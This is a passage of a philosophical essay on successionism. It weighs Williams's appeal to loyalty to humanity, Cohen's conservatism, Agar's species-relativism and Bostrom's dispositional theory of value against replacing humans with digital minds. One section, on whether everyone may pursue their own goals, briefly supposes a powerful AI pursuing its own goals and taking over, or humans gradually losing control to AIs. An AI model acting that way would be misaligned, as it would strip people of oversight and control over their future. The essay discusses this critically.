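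This reply protects Williams's view but makes it less clear who belongs to humanity. The silicon neighbours presumably count because they have lived human lives among other people. A successor descended from uploaded people might count for the same reason, and loyalty to humanity would then be a reason to side with it. The digital minds in the test case almost certainly wouldn't count, since they began as an AI and spend their time on something no human can understand.

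### Visitors from space

No other creature on Earth can argue with humans, so Williams imagines aliens who could. He treats aliens who want to eat us as an easy case. Nozick had argued that if humans claim a right to eat less intelligent animals, they must grant the same right to aliens who are as far above humans as humans are above the animals. Williams replies that it would be crazy to debate the aliens' rights at all. He quotes Max Stirner, a nineteenth-century egoist, who held that a tiger attacking him was in the right and that he was also in the right to strike it down, because he was defending himself, not a right.

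Other visitors would be harder to deal with. Some might have faces that seem to be full of worms, yet turn out to be kind and want only to live with us, rather closely. A philosopher might say that their kindness is morally relevant, unlike their looks. But Williams asks what we should think if they also set out, without aggression, to make the world more disgusting by our standards. A similar problem could arise after a handover if a kind AI filled the world with things humans couldn't bear.

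Williams's most difficult visitors are moderately good-looking, benevolent and reasonable. They have far more experience than we do of running peaceful societies, and have found that too much pride in one's species or culture makes societies unstable. So they plan to painlessly remove our prejudices and, as far as necessary, some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans, whom Williams calls collaborators, would accept this plan on principle, and he expects utilitarians to be among them. Others would resist and organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity".

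Williams compares the resisters to Basque separatists. Loyalty to one's own people is an ethical concept, even though "Basque" is not, and the resisters appeal to loyalty to their own species. Williams thinks we already have this concept and use it whenever we give humans special consideration for being human. In his view, we never have to spell it out because no other creature can appeal to loyalty to its own species. He grants that people disagree about whether group loyalty is good and that it has often gone together with lies and violence.

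Williams then questions the collaborators' argument for the plan, which would presumably rest on moral principles they shared with the aliens. Such different creatures might not be able to work out from those principles how to live together, and the best solution might be a non-aggression pact and some distance. But if the two species did live together, the shared principles might not protect human ways of life, and the aliens might know from experience that tolerating those ways of life leads to injustice. Williams says the collaborators would be right in that case.

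But suppose the aliens, as fair and well informed as ever, decide that human prejudices are incurable and that things will improve only when humans are gone. A collaborator might be reluctant to agree, but Williams doesn't see how they could be sure this reluctance wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

He reaches this question a little too quickly. A collaborator could hold, as a principle for everyone, that nobody may kill unwilling people to improve the world. Humans and aliens could each cite this principle against the other without being loyal to a species. Utilitarians can't treat such a rule as basic, so the example is most awkward for them.

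The rule wouldn't apply if the aliens persuaded humans to accept Shiller's gentle extinction, because they would kill no one. Someone who still objected would need another reason, and that reason could be loyalty to humanity. A Basque separatist wants there to be Basques in two hundred years, but not because some particular unborn Basque would otherwise be wronged. Loyalty to humanity can therefore explain why someone might care about future humans but not about the digital minds that could exist instead. The person-affecting view can't explain this, because neither group exists yet.

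### The side that does what is right

Peter Singer, the utilitarian whom Williams mainly had in mind, answered in a passage that Grau quotes. He finds it fanciful that a fair and far-sighted judge could ever decide that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if this were the case, he thinks people should reject their tribal instincts and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

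The answer assumes that people can find out which side is right without relying on any loyalty. According to a New York Review of Books review of *Peter Singer Under Fire*, which contains the exchange, Singer thinks ethics requires taking up Sidgwick's point of view of the universe, by which he means the human ability to care equally about the welfare of every sentient being. Williams agrees that people can extend their sympathies to other animals, and notes that the word for this is "humane". But he regards this sympathy as one human disposition among others, and denies that it gives anyone a position outside human life from which to correct the other dispositions.

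Savulescu concludes that if a posthuman or an alien tried to kill a human for the sake of a better world, the human could justifiably resist out of self-interest. He compares the human to a soldier who has a duty to die for his country but may have more reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether a universal morality could justify resistance, and Savulescu allows it only by letting self-interest override morality.

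Self-interest is also a poor defence of humanity, because it gives us no reason to care about humans who will live after we die. Savulescu may accept this. He thinks moral status comes in degrees, and that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

Both critics also reject Williams's claim that sharing the Ideal Observer's view would make us want to destroy the planet. They point out that the observer would register happiness too, and Singer says only an extreme pessimist would expect it to want the planet gone.

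Grau replies that the happiness might not help. He cites Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would make all of humanity happy if this required torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says he wouldn't. Grau suspects that a sane and decent being who really felt all the suffering in the world would react similarly, whatever joy it also felt. He may be right about anyone who tried to feel all that suffering. But a utilitarian can count it without feeling it all, just as a hospital manager can work out which ward most needs nurses without feeling every patient's pain.

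Grau doubts that reason will ever fully settle the dispute. Jeff McMahan, another of Williams's critics, has written that he is inclined to think we have reason to want all carnivorous species to die out, because predators cause so much suffering. Williams thought there was something crazy about trying to police nature in this way. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept such a conclusion or reject the theory that leads to it.

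In *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, Diamond (2018) holds that Singer and McMahan misunderstood Williams's essay, and connects it with his wider criticism of moral theory. This helps explain why Williams offers no principle to show that humans deserve loyalty. He didn't think people needed a theory to justify their loyalty. Anyone who wants such a principle will feel that he left the main question unanswered.

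### Humanity as family

Pugh and colleagues, including Savulescu himself, later tried to develop a more modest version of the idea. They wrote about human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's bodies and minds, and asked whether opponents of radical enhancement could defend human nature simply because it is ours, the way people favour their families and friends.

They start with a case in which you can save either two strangers drowning on the left of a pier or one person drowning on the right. If the person on the right is your brother, most people think you may save him. If he is a stranger of your race, your shared race is no excuse for letting two people drown. So a defender of partiality has to explain why some attachments justify it and others don't.

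The philosopher John Cottingham argues that an attachment justifies partiality if it would have a place in most plausible plans for human flourishing. Racial favouritism fails this test because evidence suggests that people flourish more without it. Pugh and colleagues are uneasy about the test because it implies that racism would be acceptable if it helped people flourish. One alternative they consider requires the relationship to be valuable in itself. They then have to show that belonging to the human species is valuable in this way.

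They return to the burning building, with a permanently unconscious human in one room and a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person in another. They think you must save the alien. But if the human is a person too, they find it plausible that you may choose the human. A shared history could justify this choice. Humans developed the capacities that make them persons over a long biological and cultural history in which only humans took part. Chimpanzees share much of our earlier history but not this part.

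The authors stress that this would give only weak reasons, which people may act on only once they have met their stricter duties to non-human persons. McMahan, whom they cite, doubts that species membership has this sort of value, and says that even if it did, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans. Partiality for humanity does little more than break a tie, unlike partiality for your brother, which lets you save him instead of two other people. The authors also warn that if their account fails, partiality for humanity may be a prejudice like racism after all.

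A preference for humans that only breaks ties would count for very little against the 10 trillion happy minds of future C. But the people in the building already exist and need help. If a successor doesn't exist yet, humans arguably have no duty to rescue it, so even a weak preference for their own kind might be reason enough not to build it. The same preference would justify much less once the successor existed.

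A successor might also claim part of the shared history. An AI that learned from human text inherits some human culture, but it does not share the biological history that Pugh and colleagues also mention.

Pugh and colleagues compare Williams with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose someone could build a grander Great Pyramid, but only by demolishing the original and building on the same spot. On Cohen's view, the fact that the original is valuable and already exists is a reason to keep it. He called this particular valuing. Personal valuing depends on someone's own connection to a thing, as when a family keeps a battered dining table because of the conversations they have had around it.

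Cohen thought both apply to humanity, because humans are valuable creatures and they are also us. He wouldn't want to remove all of humanity's bad features, such as envy, partly because they belong to the whole that people cherish. He allowed that a large enough gain could outweigh this bias, but thought people should still mourn what they had lost.

Opponents of successionism sometimes compare it to replacing a forest with plastic plants that are greener than real ones. Hardly anyone thinks plastic plants are an improvement, so a fairer comparison would be a living forest with taller trees, more kinds of animals and no ticks. Many people would gladly have such a forest somewhere, and some would accept it in place of a poor one, but they might still object to clearing every existing forest to make room for it. Cohen's view explains that objection better than any claim that the new forest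 would be worse. Pugh and colleagues suspect, however, that his view may be just a bias in favour of whatever already exists.

### If humans may, so may machines

Suppose that humans live beside the digital minds. If humans may favour humans because they are human, it seems that the minds may favour one another because they are digital minds. Species loyalty gives humans no ground to complain. Williams's example allows for this, because his aliens could have a loyalty of their own. In Stirner's remark, the man and the tiger are both in the right.

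Loyalty can justify a fight without showing who ought to win. Humans would probably lose a fight against superintelligent minds. To persuade the minds to spare them, humans would need a reason that also mattered to the minds, and "we are human" might not be one. A non-aggression pact would work only if the minds had something to gain from it or already cared about keeping their word.

Some people defend humanity more bluntly than Williams does, arguing that humans may protect themselves and their descendants, and pursue their own goals, without proving that those goals are best. On this view, humans would not have to hand over the planet even if someone proved that another kind of being would make better use of it. The view is attractive because humans would no longer have to justify their existence.

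But the people who build AI have goals too, and could go ahead without proving that theirs were best. A powerful enough AI could then pursue its own goals on the same grounds and take over. If everyone may act this way, whoever is strongest will end up with everything. A defender could add that nobody may seize what belongs to someone else, but this is a moral rule for everybody and would itself need a defence. The rule also might not be enough, since humans could gradually lose control by selling their land and companies to AIs.

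Williams's appeal to loyalty is more useful as an argument against the people building the successor, because it concerns what members owe their group. A Basque separatist can accuse another Basque of betrayal. Similarly, a human who helps build humanity's replacement might be disloyal even if nobody's rights are violated.

However, the accusation may have no force against someone who feels no loyalty. As Grau explains, Williams held that people have a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motives they already have. These motives include loyalties and emotional reactions as well as desires. Some successionists feel no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to the machines of that time. Williams could hope that more imagination would change their minds, but he couldn't insist that they had a reason to side with humanity regardless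 of what they felt.

Panickssery, who opposes successionism, accepts much of this. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She objects because she prefers her own kind, and she compares this to preferring her family. She wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, but she doesn't expect strangers to prefer her family to their own.

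She also says that biology has hardwired this preference into her. That explains why she has it but doesn't justify it. People may also have an inborn urge to hurt their rivals, and most try to control it. A better defence is that she still endorses her preference after thinking about it, as most people endorse loving their children.

Her loyalty to humanity could survive very gradual change, in which each generation comes from the last and approves of the next, but she objects to a break in the line of descent. She imagines chimpanzees raising llamas for meat, until the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. However good the llamas were, they would not be the chimpanzees' descendants. By this test, a successor that began as an AI would be on the other side, while distant descendants of humans might be on ours even if they were just as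 strange.

The symmetry is incomplete until the digital minds exist, because humans who decline to build them aren't overriding anybody's rival loyalty. Loyalty is therefore a better argument against creating a successor than against one that already exists. Designers might also try to make minds loyal to humans, but this would raise the problem of shaping someone's preferences to get their consent.

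Part of Cohen's view avoids the symmetry problem. Someone with no ties to Egypt can have a reason to preserve the Great Pyramid, and a digital mind with no loyalty to humans could have the same kind of reason to preserve humanity. But once digital minds had a valuable civilisation of their own, humans would have the same kind of reason not to destroy it.

### Loyalty is not a ranking

A woman who saves her own child from a fire need not think the other children in the building are worth less. She can admit that two deaths are worse than one, and that the other mothers would be right to save their own children first. Similarly, someone could believe that the digital minds' civilisation would be better than anything humans will ever achieve and still vote against building it. For those who side with humanity, a high estimate of a successor's worth needn't settle what humans should do, though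 taking that side doesn't help us judge what the successor would be worth.

The two questions seem to have been confused at Musk's birthday party. Musk reportedly replied that he was pro-human, which said whose side he was on but didn't dispute Page's point about value. If Page took the reply as a claim that humans are worth more, he had reason to call it a bias. But if Musk was only declaring his loyalty, Page would have needed to show that the loyalty was wrong.

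Even people who reject loyalty as a basic principle can accept some of it. According to the review in The New York Review of Books, Singer thinks that close attachments are among the greatest sources of happiness, so the world goes better if parents give priority to their own children. But he doesn't think this entitles them to buy their children luxuries while others lack basic necessities. A similar limit on loyalty to humanity seems reasonable. Humans might be entitled to refuse to go extinct to make way for happier minds, but not to keep other minds suffering for the sake of cheaper electricity.

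Singer's defence of partiality is also conditional. If loyalty to humanity reduced overall happiness by keeping trillions of happy minds from existing, he would have no impartial reason left to approve of it. Grau doesn't make loyalty depend on total happiness, but he leaves open how strong it should be and allows that a non-human could in some circumstances have a moral status equal to a human's or even higher.

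Pope Leo's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* bases its defence of humanity on human dignity instead of loyalty. In Catholic teaching, this dignity is a worth that God gives every human being, whether or not anyone takes their side. If humans have it, the digital minds would have to respect it too, and couldn't dismiss it by saying that they were loyal to one another.

The difficulty with appealing to human dignity is that digital minds might not believe in it. Williams would see in it the old religious idea of absolute importance. A Catholic can answer that the idea is true. But even if every human has this dignity, a believer would need a further argument to show that digital minds don't.

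## Values that hold only for one species

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013) that what makes a life worth having depends partly on the species of whoever lives it. If so, humans can rank the life of a far more capable being below their own without making a mistake. People who side with humanity out of loyalty can still admit that the digital minds' civilisation would be better, but Agar thinks they may not need to.

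Both books are mainly about people who alter themselves. Agar opposes radical enhancement, which he describes in *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010) as raising human attributes and abilities far above what is now possible for humans. His examples, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, include living for a thousand years and running a marathon in fifteen minutes. He has no general objection to moderate enhancement, such as a genetic change that would let an ordinary person compete with today's elite athletes.

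### The argument

Agar calls his view species-relativism. He holds that what members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another, and he takes this to justify rejecting radical enhancement. His summary of the argument leaves out some steps. John Danaher, whose case for artificial offspring came up earlier, supplied them in a blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011). Slightly shortened, the argument runs:

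1. Humans should do what promotes or honours their values, and should not do what fails to.
2. Ways of living that one species properly values may lack value for another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. So it may create beings whose ways of living lack value for humans.
5. So humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

Agar's relativism is limited. He rejects cultural relativism, and he allows that different species may share some values, since all of them might suffer pain. In a 2007 essay he called some values universal, among them the moral status of persons and the elimination of horrible diseases, but he thought that valuing human achievements was local, like a parent's special regard for their own child. By this division, humans would have to respect the digital minds if the minds were persons, but they wouldn't have to see any value in how the minds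 spend their time.

Agar borrows a distinction from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre to explain how an activity could be valuable for only one species. Chess has external goods, such as prize money, and internal goods, such as the experience of planning an attack, which can be had only by playing. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with the same power on a chip in her brain would win more prizes, but Agar thinks she would miss what Kasparov gained from developing his talent over many years.

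Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) describes two ways of measuring enhancement that Agar builds on this distinction. The objective ideal holds that more of a good capacity never makes a life worse, though each addition may be worth less than the last. The anthropocentric ideal uses human standards, by which too much of a capacity can make a life worse. For example, an extra 100 IQ points might improve someone's life, but an extra 500 might make it worse. Danaher, who also wrote this post, suspects that people who favour the objective ideal could count internal goods too. The player with the chip might get bored with chess and take up a harder game with its own internal goods.

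Agar answers that humans have no stake in those new goods. He thinks humans are rightly uninterested in activities they cannot accurately imagine doing, as Danaher (2014) explains in *Should we bet on radical enhancement?* People still watch 1,500-metre races, even though cars are faster, because they can imagine being the runner. This explains the appeal of sport quite well, but it is less convincing as an account of what is worth having. Someone deaf from birth may be unable to imagine hearing a string quartet but still be glad that other people can hear one.

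Danaher regards the first premise as fairly harmless, but its second half is too strong. Something can lack value for humans without being bad for them. If posthuman lives were worth nothing to humans, humans would have no reason to create posthumans or to prevent their creation. Agar also has to show that radical enhancement would deprive people of something they value.

### The Body Snatchers

He does this with *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a 1956 film in which aliens take over people's bodies and minds while they sleep. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells it, the victims keep all their personal memories but have the aliens' values, which they cannot examine critically. They no longer feel love, ambition, desire or faith. They find life enormously better without rejection and failure, and they try to convert everyone else.

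In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies (2017) reads Agar as claiming that being one of these "pod people" isn't objectively bad, since they are satisfied with their lot. On this reading, a human would still make a mistake by becoming one, even if she knew that she would have reason to be glad afterwards. In *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (2018), Agar later defended the general rule that someone facing such a deep change may give priority to her present attitudes over those she expects to have after it.

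Suppose a woman learns that the aliens will reach her street tonight. If they convert her, tomorrow she will remember her wedding, feel nothing about it, and want only to convert her husband. She will also be perfectly content. If her contentment showed that the change was worth making, she would have no reason to run, but most people think she has a very good one. So Agar is right that approving of a change afterwards doesn't show that it was worth making.

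But some of the horror comes from details of the film that have little to do with species. The victims are asleep, so they never agree to the change, and afterwards they can't question their new values. Suppose instead that people converted only after months of thought and could still criticise what they had become. The husband would still lose his wife, but the case would look more like a religious conversion than an invasion.

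The reviewer makes a historical objection. The film appeared at the height of American anti-communism, when many people thought communists were brainwashed. The reviewer imagines that Romans saw the early Christians in much the same way, and that white southerners saw the civil rights movement as a threat to their fundamental values. All these groups gave priority to the attitudes they already had. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, similarly suggests that our ancestors might have prevented the decline of many sexual taboos if they had foreseen it.

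These examples show that present attitudes can be badly mistaken. They don't show that later attitudes deserve priority instead. Segregation was wrong because of what it did to black Americans, and it would have been wrong even if white southerners had never changed their minds. Agar's definition allows for mistaken attitudes, because it mentions only what a species *properly* values. But his rule about priority doesn't help people tell which of their values are proper.

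### Whether species is the right boundary

Agar uses a common biological definition of a species as a group whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. He thinks there is a good chance that radically enhanced people and ordinary people would stop having children together. Blackford doubts this because he thinks the barriers would be mostly psychological. Even if ageless people tended to marry one another, as rich people in Hollywood do, they might not cut themselves off completely.

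Blackford also points out that Agar's main worries don't depend on whether people can interbreed. Agar fears that people with extremely long lives would become terrified of death and less attached to those they love. Both could happen to someone who can still have children with an unenhanced partner. If a harmless mutation divided humanity into two groups that couldn't interbreed, they would be two species by Agar's definition, but they could still share a sense of humor.

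Bronstein (2010), in a review of *Humanity's End*, suggests defining a species as a group engaged in a common act of social reproduction, which means roughly that its members hand on a way of life together. Humans and chimpanzees don't share a way of life in this sense. For example, Bronstein notes that few humans take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair. This definition fits differences in value better than one based on breeding, but it might count some AIs as members of our species. For example, an AI that taught children to read and told them the old stories would do more to hand on a human way of life than many humans do.

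Davies thinks Agar's argument doesn't need to appeal to species, because what matters is how important a value is to the person, not how typical it is of humans. He imagines a young radical who worries that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalism is an entirely human way of life, yet she has reason to resist becoming a person who lives that way. Someone else might be troubled by the few emotions he has and long to be rid of them, and for him becoming a pod person might not be so bad.

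Davies therefore restates Agar's argument in terms of personal values, especially close relationships. People in love don't usually look for someone who could provide companionship more efficiently. This loyalty is a form of the bias G. A. Cohen described in favour of valuable things that already exist, and it gives people some reason to avoid changes that would end their attachments.

Davies thinks the reason is real but can be outweighed by others. Agar predicts that if both members of a couple became vastly cleverer, their interests would diverge. Davies sees no particular reason to expect this, since a woman who had outgrown Bach would probably still love music, and so might her partner. He adds that the worry arises only with very powerful enhancements, whose benefits may be large enough to outweigh it.

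If people judge a successor by their personal values, there may be no single human verdict on it. Blackford grants that people nearly everywhere care about their society's security, their own children and, to some extent, strangers. He thinks they disagree beyond a minimum of this kind, and that some of their disagreements are permanent. Samuel and Faggella, both human, judge an AI successor very differently. Species-relativism would explain why a digital mind might disagree with both of them, but we can't use it to decide which of them represents human values.

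### Why not change perspective?

Danaher also asks why, if posthuman life lacks value only from a human perspective, we shouldn't move to a perspective from which it has value. People who find opera tedious sometimes learn to love it. Agar replies that boundaries between species are more likely to be morally significant than boundaries between cultures. Even if species boundaries are morally significant, that doesn't show that nobody should cross them.

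The transhumanists Nick Bostrom and James Hughes answered Agar's 2007 essay in letters to the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal, under the heading *Human vs. Posthuman* (2007). Bostrom wrote that the chance to become posthuman can be good for us much as the chance to grow up is good for an infant. The comparison is awkward for Agar because, if present attitudes always had priority, a child devoted to her toys should take a "Peter Pan pill" that would keep her childish forever.

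Agar thinks a person shouldn't keep enhancing herself, because she would never reach the long period of fairly stable interests that growing up leads to. Davies replies with a story about an endless beach that gets slightly better the further you walk. Anyone who always walked on would never sit down and enjoy it, but most people would eventually decide that they had gone far enough. An enhanced person could likewise stop enhancing herself at some point. Davies thinks it matters that a life has a stable period, but that this period doesn't have to come at the stage humans now call adulthood.

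Blackford adds that people's present values usually include some openness to having different ones. People choose to become parents or doctors, knowing that this will change what they care about. But nobody has met a radically enhanced person, whereas medical students have met doctors. Agar makes a similar complaint in his reply to Bostrom, whom he compares to someone who buys a house "sight unseen". This ignorance is a good reason to go slowly, but it would be just as good a reason if human and posthuman values turned out to be the same.

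Hughes asks people to respect one another's decision to value their humanness or not, which he thinks Agar's own distinction between universal and local values allows. Agar answers that he doesn't consider becoming posthuman immoral or irrational in itself, but he doubts that posthumans and humans would treat each other as equals. He compares this to leaving a pile of money on a street corner, where a piece of paper with your name on it ought to be enough to protect it, but people still use banks.

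### The precautionary version

The premises about posthumans concern only what *may* happen, so Agar appeals to precaution to reach a firm "should not". According to a passage that Bronstein quotes, Agar's approach "places the onus on radical enhancement's defenders" to show that they can avoid the dark scenarios he describes. Danaher accordingly rewrites the first premise to state that humans should not pursue anything that might fail to promote or honour their values.

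Taken literally, this would forbid nearly everything, including having children. Danaher turns to the philosopher Neil Manson, who treats the precautionary principle as a template with three blanks: how bad the feared outcome must be, how strong the evidence must be that the activity could cause it, and what people should do to prevent it. A ban on whatever experts have good grounds to think could wipe out humanity would be strict but usable, unlike a ban on whatever might, for all anyone knows, lead to lives that humans don't value. Danaher had read only the first two chapters when he wrote this, and thought that Agar still had to fill in the blanks.

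If the mere possibility of harm is enough evidence to apply the precautionary principle, then the principle forbids both building a superintelligence and not building one, because humanity might one day face a plague that only a superintelligence could stop.

The precautionary principle also doesn't establish what counts as a bad outcome. Posthumans might be delighted with their lives, and their existence would be a loss only by human standards. So the precautionary version depends on species-relativism and can't be used to support it. The principle is easier to apply to replacement by AI, because the end of humanity is a terrible outcome by most human standards.

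### The human form of life

*Moral Enhancement and the Human Condition* (2018) makes the related claim that judgements of human goodness rest on the human form of life. The best-known modern version of this idea is in Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001). Shallow roots are a defect in an oak because of the way oaks live, and a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective as a wolf. In the same way, courage is a virtue in humans because they are easily hurt and often have to face danger for something they care about. A mind that kept several backups of itself might not need courage.

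Shallow roots are bad in an oak no matter who is judging, so this view differs from Agar's kind of relativism. A human could therefore judge the digital minds by the standards of their own form of life, if someone could find out what that form of life was.

But it is unclear whether an AI has a form of life in this sense. A botanist knows what is normal for oaks because they have lived in much the same way for a very long time. Engineers could change an AI's aims overnight, and two copies of it could soon have little in common. If the designers' intentions were the standard instead, a mind that refused to carry out a cruel design would count as defective.

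We could understand human and AI forms of life perfectly and still not know which ought to exist. An AI that never lost its temper would not be a better human than we are, because it would not be human. To call it a better *being*, we would need a standard that applies to both humans and AIs.

### A successor that was never human

Much of Agar's argument changes when the successor begins as an AI. He no longer has to show that a new species might appear, since an AI is not human by any biological definition. But the Body Snatchers example no longer helps him much, because nobody is transformed. He usually asks whether enhancement would be good for the person who undergoes it, and he warns that she would lose her marriage or her love of chess. An AI that finds chess dull has not lost anything, and its boredom doesn't stop humans from enjoying the game.

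The phrase "lack value for humans" is ambiguous in the same way as Samuel's "value to" when it is applied to an AI successor. It could mean that the minds' way of life does humans no good, which may well be true, but humans can still care about that way of life. It could also mean that humans don't care about the minds' way of life, which is false of anyone who is glad that the minds are happy. Agar would need to add that humans shouldn't care about lives they can't share, which is hard to reconcile with his view that respect for persons is universal.

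The loss does carry over. If the digital minds replaced humanity, everything whose value depends on humans taking part would end, from village football to falling in love as humans do it. Agar could say that, by human standards, no amount of the minds' strange activity would make up for this. He might even have a better case here than against enhancement, since an enhanced person gets something in return for what she gives up. But this objection doesn't count against minds that live beside humans and leave them alone.

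The Body Snatchers example applies again if humans hand over control and live on. After several generations under a kind and persuasive AI, people might come to share its values and be content. Their contentment would be weak evidence that the handover had been a good idea, for the same reason that the pod people's contentment is weak evidence that their transformation was. Agar is less worried by slow change, because it lets people go on relating to their former selves and their children. Davies is less sure that slowness removes the loss. He describes a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics and end up staying together for appearances. They have no regrets and think their youthful love was naïve. Davies thinks that if they had seen this coming, they would have had strong reasons to resist it.

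### From relativity to silence

Suppose that Agar is right and value is relative to species. It is tempting to conclude that humans can't judge a successor at all:

1. Value is relative to species.
2. The successor is not human.
3. So no human can judge what the successor is worth.

If value is relative to species, the successor still has some value relative to humans, which may be high, low or nil, and humans can try to work out which. The conclusion that they can't judge its value therefore needs another premise. Agar himself makes a judgement of this kind when he ranks posthuman lives below human ones. Williams reasoned similarly in a passage that Pugh and colleagues quote, where he said that human beings are important from one point of view, "namely ours".

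Perhaps a judgement of value counts only if it holds for everyone. In that case humans can't judge the successor, but the successor can't judge itself either, and there is no answer that humans are failing to find. Similarly, a man who says the soup tastes good to him hasn't missed a further fact about whether it tastes good apart from anyone's taste.

A more popular premise is that one should judge each kind of being only by its own standard. Williams attacked a similar idea about cultures, which he called vulgar relativism, in his book *Morality* (1972). Its proponents claim that "right" only ever means right for a particular society, then conclude that it is wrong, for everyone, to condemn what other societies do. The premise about species has the same inconsistency. If it applies to every species, then at least one value is not relative to species. If it is relative too, humans can ask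 whether they accept it. Few would, because accepting it would leave them no objection to the body snatchers, who do very well by their own standard.

In the Hastings Center Report, Agar and Bostrom agree that we can't dismiss the human verdict just by assuming that a superintelligence would judge better. Agar had argued that dogs' superior sense of smell gives us no reason to adopt their values. Bostrom accepts that we have no general reason to value something just because some posthuman would. A posthuman could be brilliant and have keen senses but be morally corrupt, or have no feeling for what is valuable. He adds that if values are subjective, we have even less reason to defer to a posthuman, because its values might not be ours. If values hold only for one species, the case for leaving the question to the AI is therefore weaker, since an expert's advice is most useful to people who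 are trying to find out the same thing as the expert.

The remaining possible premise is that nobody can judge what they don't understand. This premise has force, but it doesn't depend on values being relative to a species, because the same difficulty arises if good is absolute, as Moore held.

The premise also applies only to the parts of the successor's life that humans fail to understand. In the test case, the minds feel and enjoy their lives, and no humans are left. Someone who thinks nothing could make up for the end of humanity can reach a verdict from these facts, and so can someone who thinks only happiness counts. People who also care what the minds do with their time have to leave that part of the assessment blank. Agar, who thinks humans are right to take no interest in what they can't imagine doing, would presumably score it zero. That score is reasonable as a measure of how much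 the activity benefits humans, but it is a guess about how good the activity is by human values.

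## Human values that reach beyond human understanding

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom argues that some posthuman ways of living may already be human values, even though no human can yet appreciate them. He therefore rejects the assumption that people can value only what they can grasp. Anyone who gives the digital minds' activity a score of zero because no human can imagine doing it is making that assumption.

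### Chimpanzees and butterflies

His argument starts from the analogy behind the test case, that humans are to posthumans as chimpanzees are to humans. He pictures the human way of life as a tiny part of a much larger range of possible ways to live, and thinks some of the others may well be extremely valuable.

The analogy shows how much a mind can miss, but not that what it misses is good. Chimpanzees understand neither string quartets nor slave markets, and the digital minds' strange activity could be the equivalent of either.

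Some transhumanists thought the gap would be even wider. In September 1998 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote to the Extropians email list, a transhumanist forum, that the coming change would very likely be as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or a human and a goldfish. Others compared humans to insects, which made any attempt to understand posthumans look hopeless.

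Hal Finney, another member of the list, challenged the insect analogy. He pointed out that insects probably understand nothing at all, so their failure to understand humans proves little. But evolution has given them a simple working model of the world. A butterfly's model leads it to avoid large animals, including humans, and since people do sometimes try to catch butterflies, the model is right about what matters most to the butterfly. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans with equally crude models. Finney concluded that humans might similarly predict some of what posthumans would do without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

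But predicting what someone will do is different from knowing what their life is worth. The butterfly's model covers what humans might do to butterflies. A human with a similar model of the digital minds could tell whether they were dangerous or useful to humans, which is most of what the human-benefit measure requires. That model would not help with the other measures, just as a butterfly could not use its model to judge whether human lives are worth living.

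### Lewis's theory

Bostrom draws on the philosopher David Lewis to explain how something beyond human understanding could still be a human value. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999), first published in 1989, starts from the rough idea that "values are what we are disposed to value".

A disposition is a tendency to react in a certain way under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even in a cupboard, because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, something can be a value for you now because of how you would react to it under conditions that may never arise. As Bostrom summarises the theory, your values are exactly the things you would want to want if you were perfectly acquainted with them and thinking as clearly as possible.

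The phrase "want to want" excludes desires that people would rather not have. A smoker who is trying to give up wants a cigarette but doesn't want to want one. Bostrom's argument then goes as follows:

1. Something is a value for you if you would want to want it under ideal acquaintance and reflection.
2. Nobody is ideally acquainted with everything, and nobody thinks perfectly clearly.
3. So some things may be values for you although you don't want them now, or even want to want them.
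4. Some posthuman ways of living may be among these things.
5. So posthuman goods may be human values already.

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, the philosopher Andrés Pablo Vaccari (2019) repeats an example from Agar that makes the third step easier to accept. A man who likes music might not understand or enjoy Bach's Mass in B Minor. If he would enjoy it once he knew it well, the Mass may already be among his musical values. Bostrom can therefore say that exploring posthuman life doesn't mean giving up human values. He writes that the right way to favour human beings is by "enabling us to realize our ideals better".

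Bostrom gives a more everyday example in his half of *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007). Most people want to stay healthy. If lethal diseases disappeared and other causes of death stayed the same, life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years, so fulfilling this ordinary wish could lead to a posthuman lifespan. This is a good reply to the claim that posthuman goods must be alien to us. But humans can understand a healthy thousand years even though their bodies can't last that long, since everyone who has been well for a day knows roughly what it would consist of. The digital minds' activity is a harder case because humans have no similar experience to start from.

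### Applying the test

Suppose that Ana, a teacher alive today, hears about the digital minds' activity and shrugs. On Lewis's theory, the activity is a value for her now if and only if she would want to want it, given perfect knowledge of it and clear thinking. Whether she would doesn't depend on her shrug, the minds' enthusiasm, or whether anyone ever builds the minds. The question has an answer, but Ana has no way to find it out.

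In the variant where the minds feel nothing, perfect acquaintance with the activity would include knowing that nobody enjoys it. Ana might still admire it, as people admire an elegant proof, but if she cares mainly about how lives feel, she would predictably judge it to have little value.

Bostrom concludes only that posthuman goods *may* be human values. It is equally possible that Ana would find the activity trivial or revolting if she were perfectly acquainted with it. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) grants that even if everybody thought it desirable to become posthuman, it might not be valuable on a dispositional theory. The people judging it would be neither perfectly rational nor perfectly informed, and might change their minds if they learned more.

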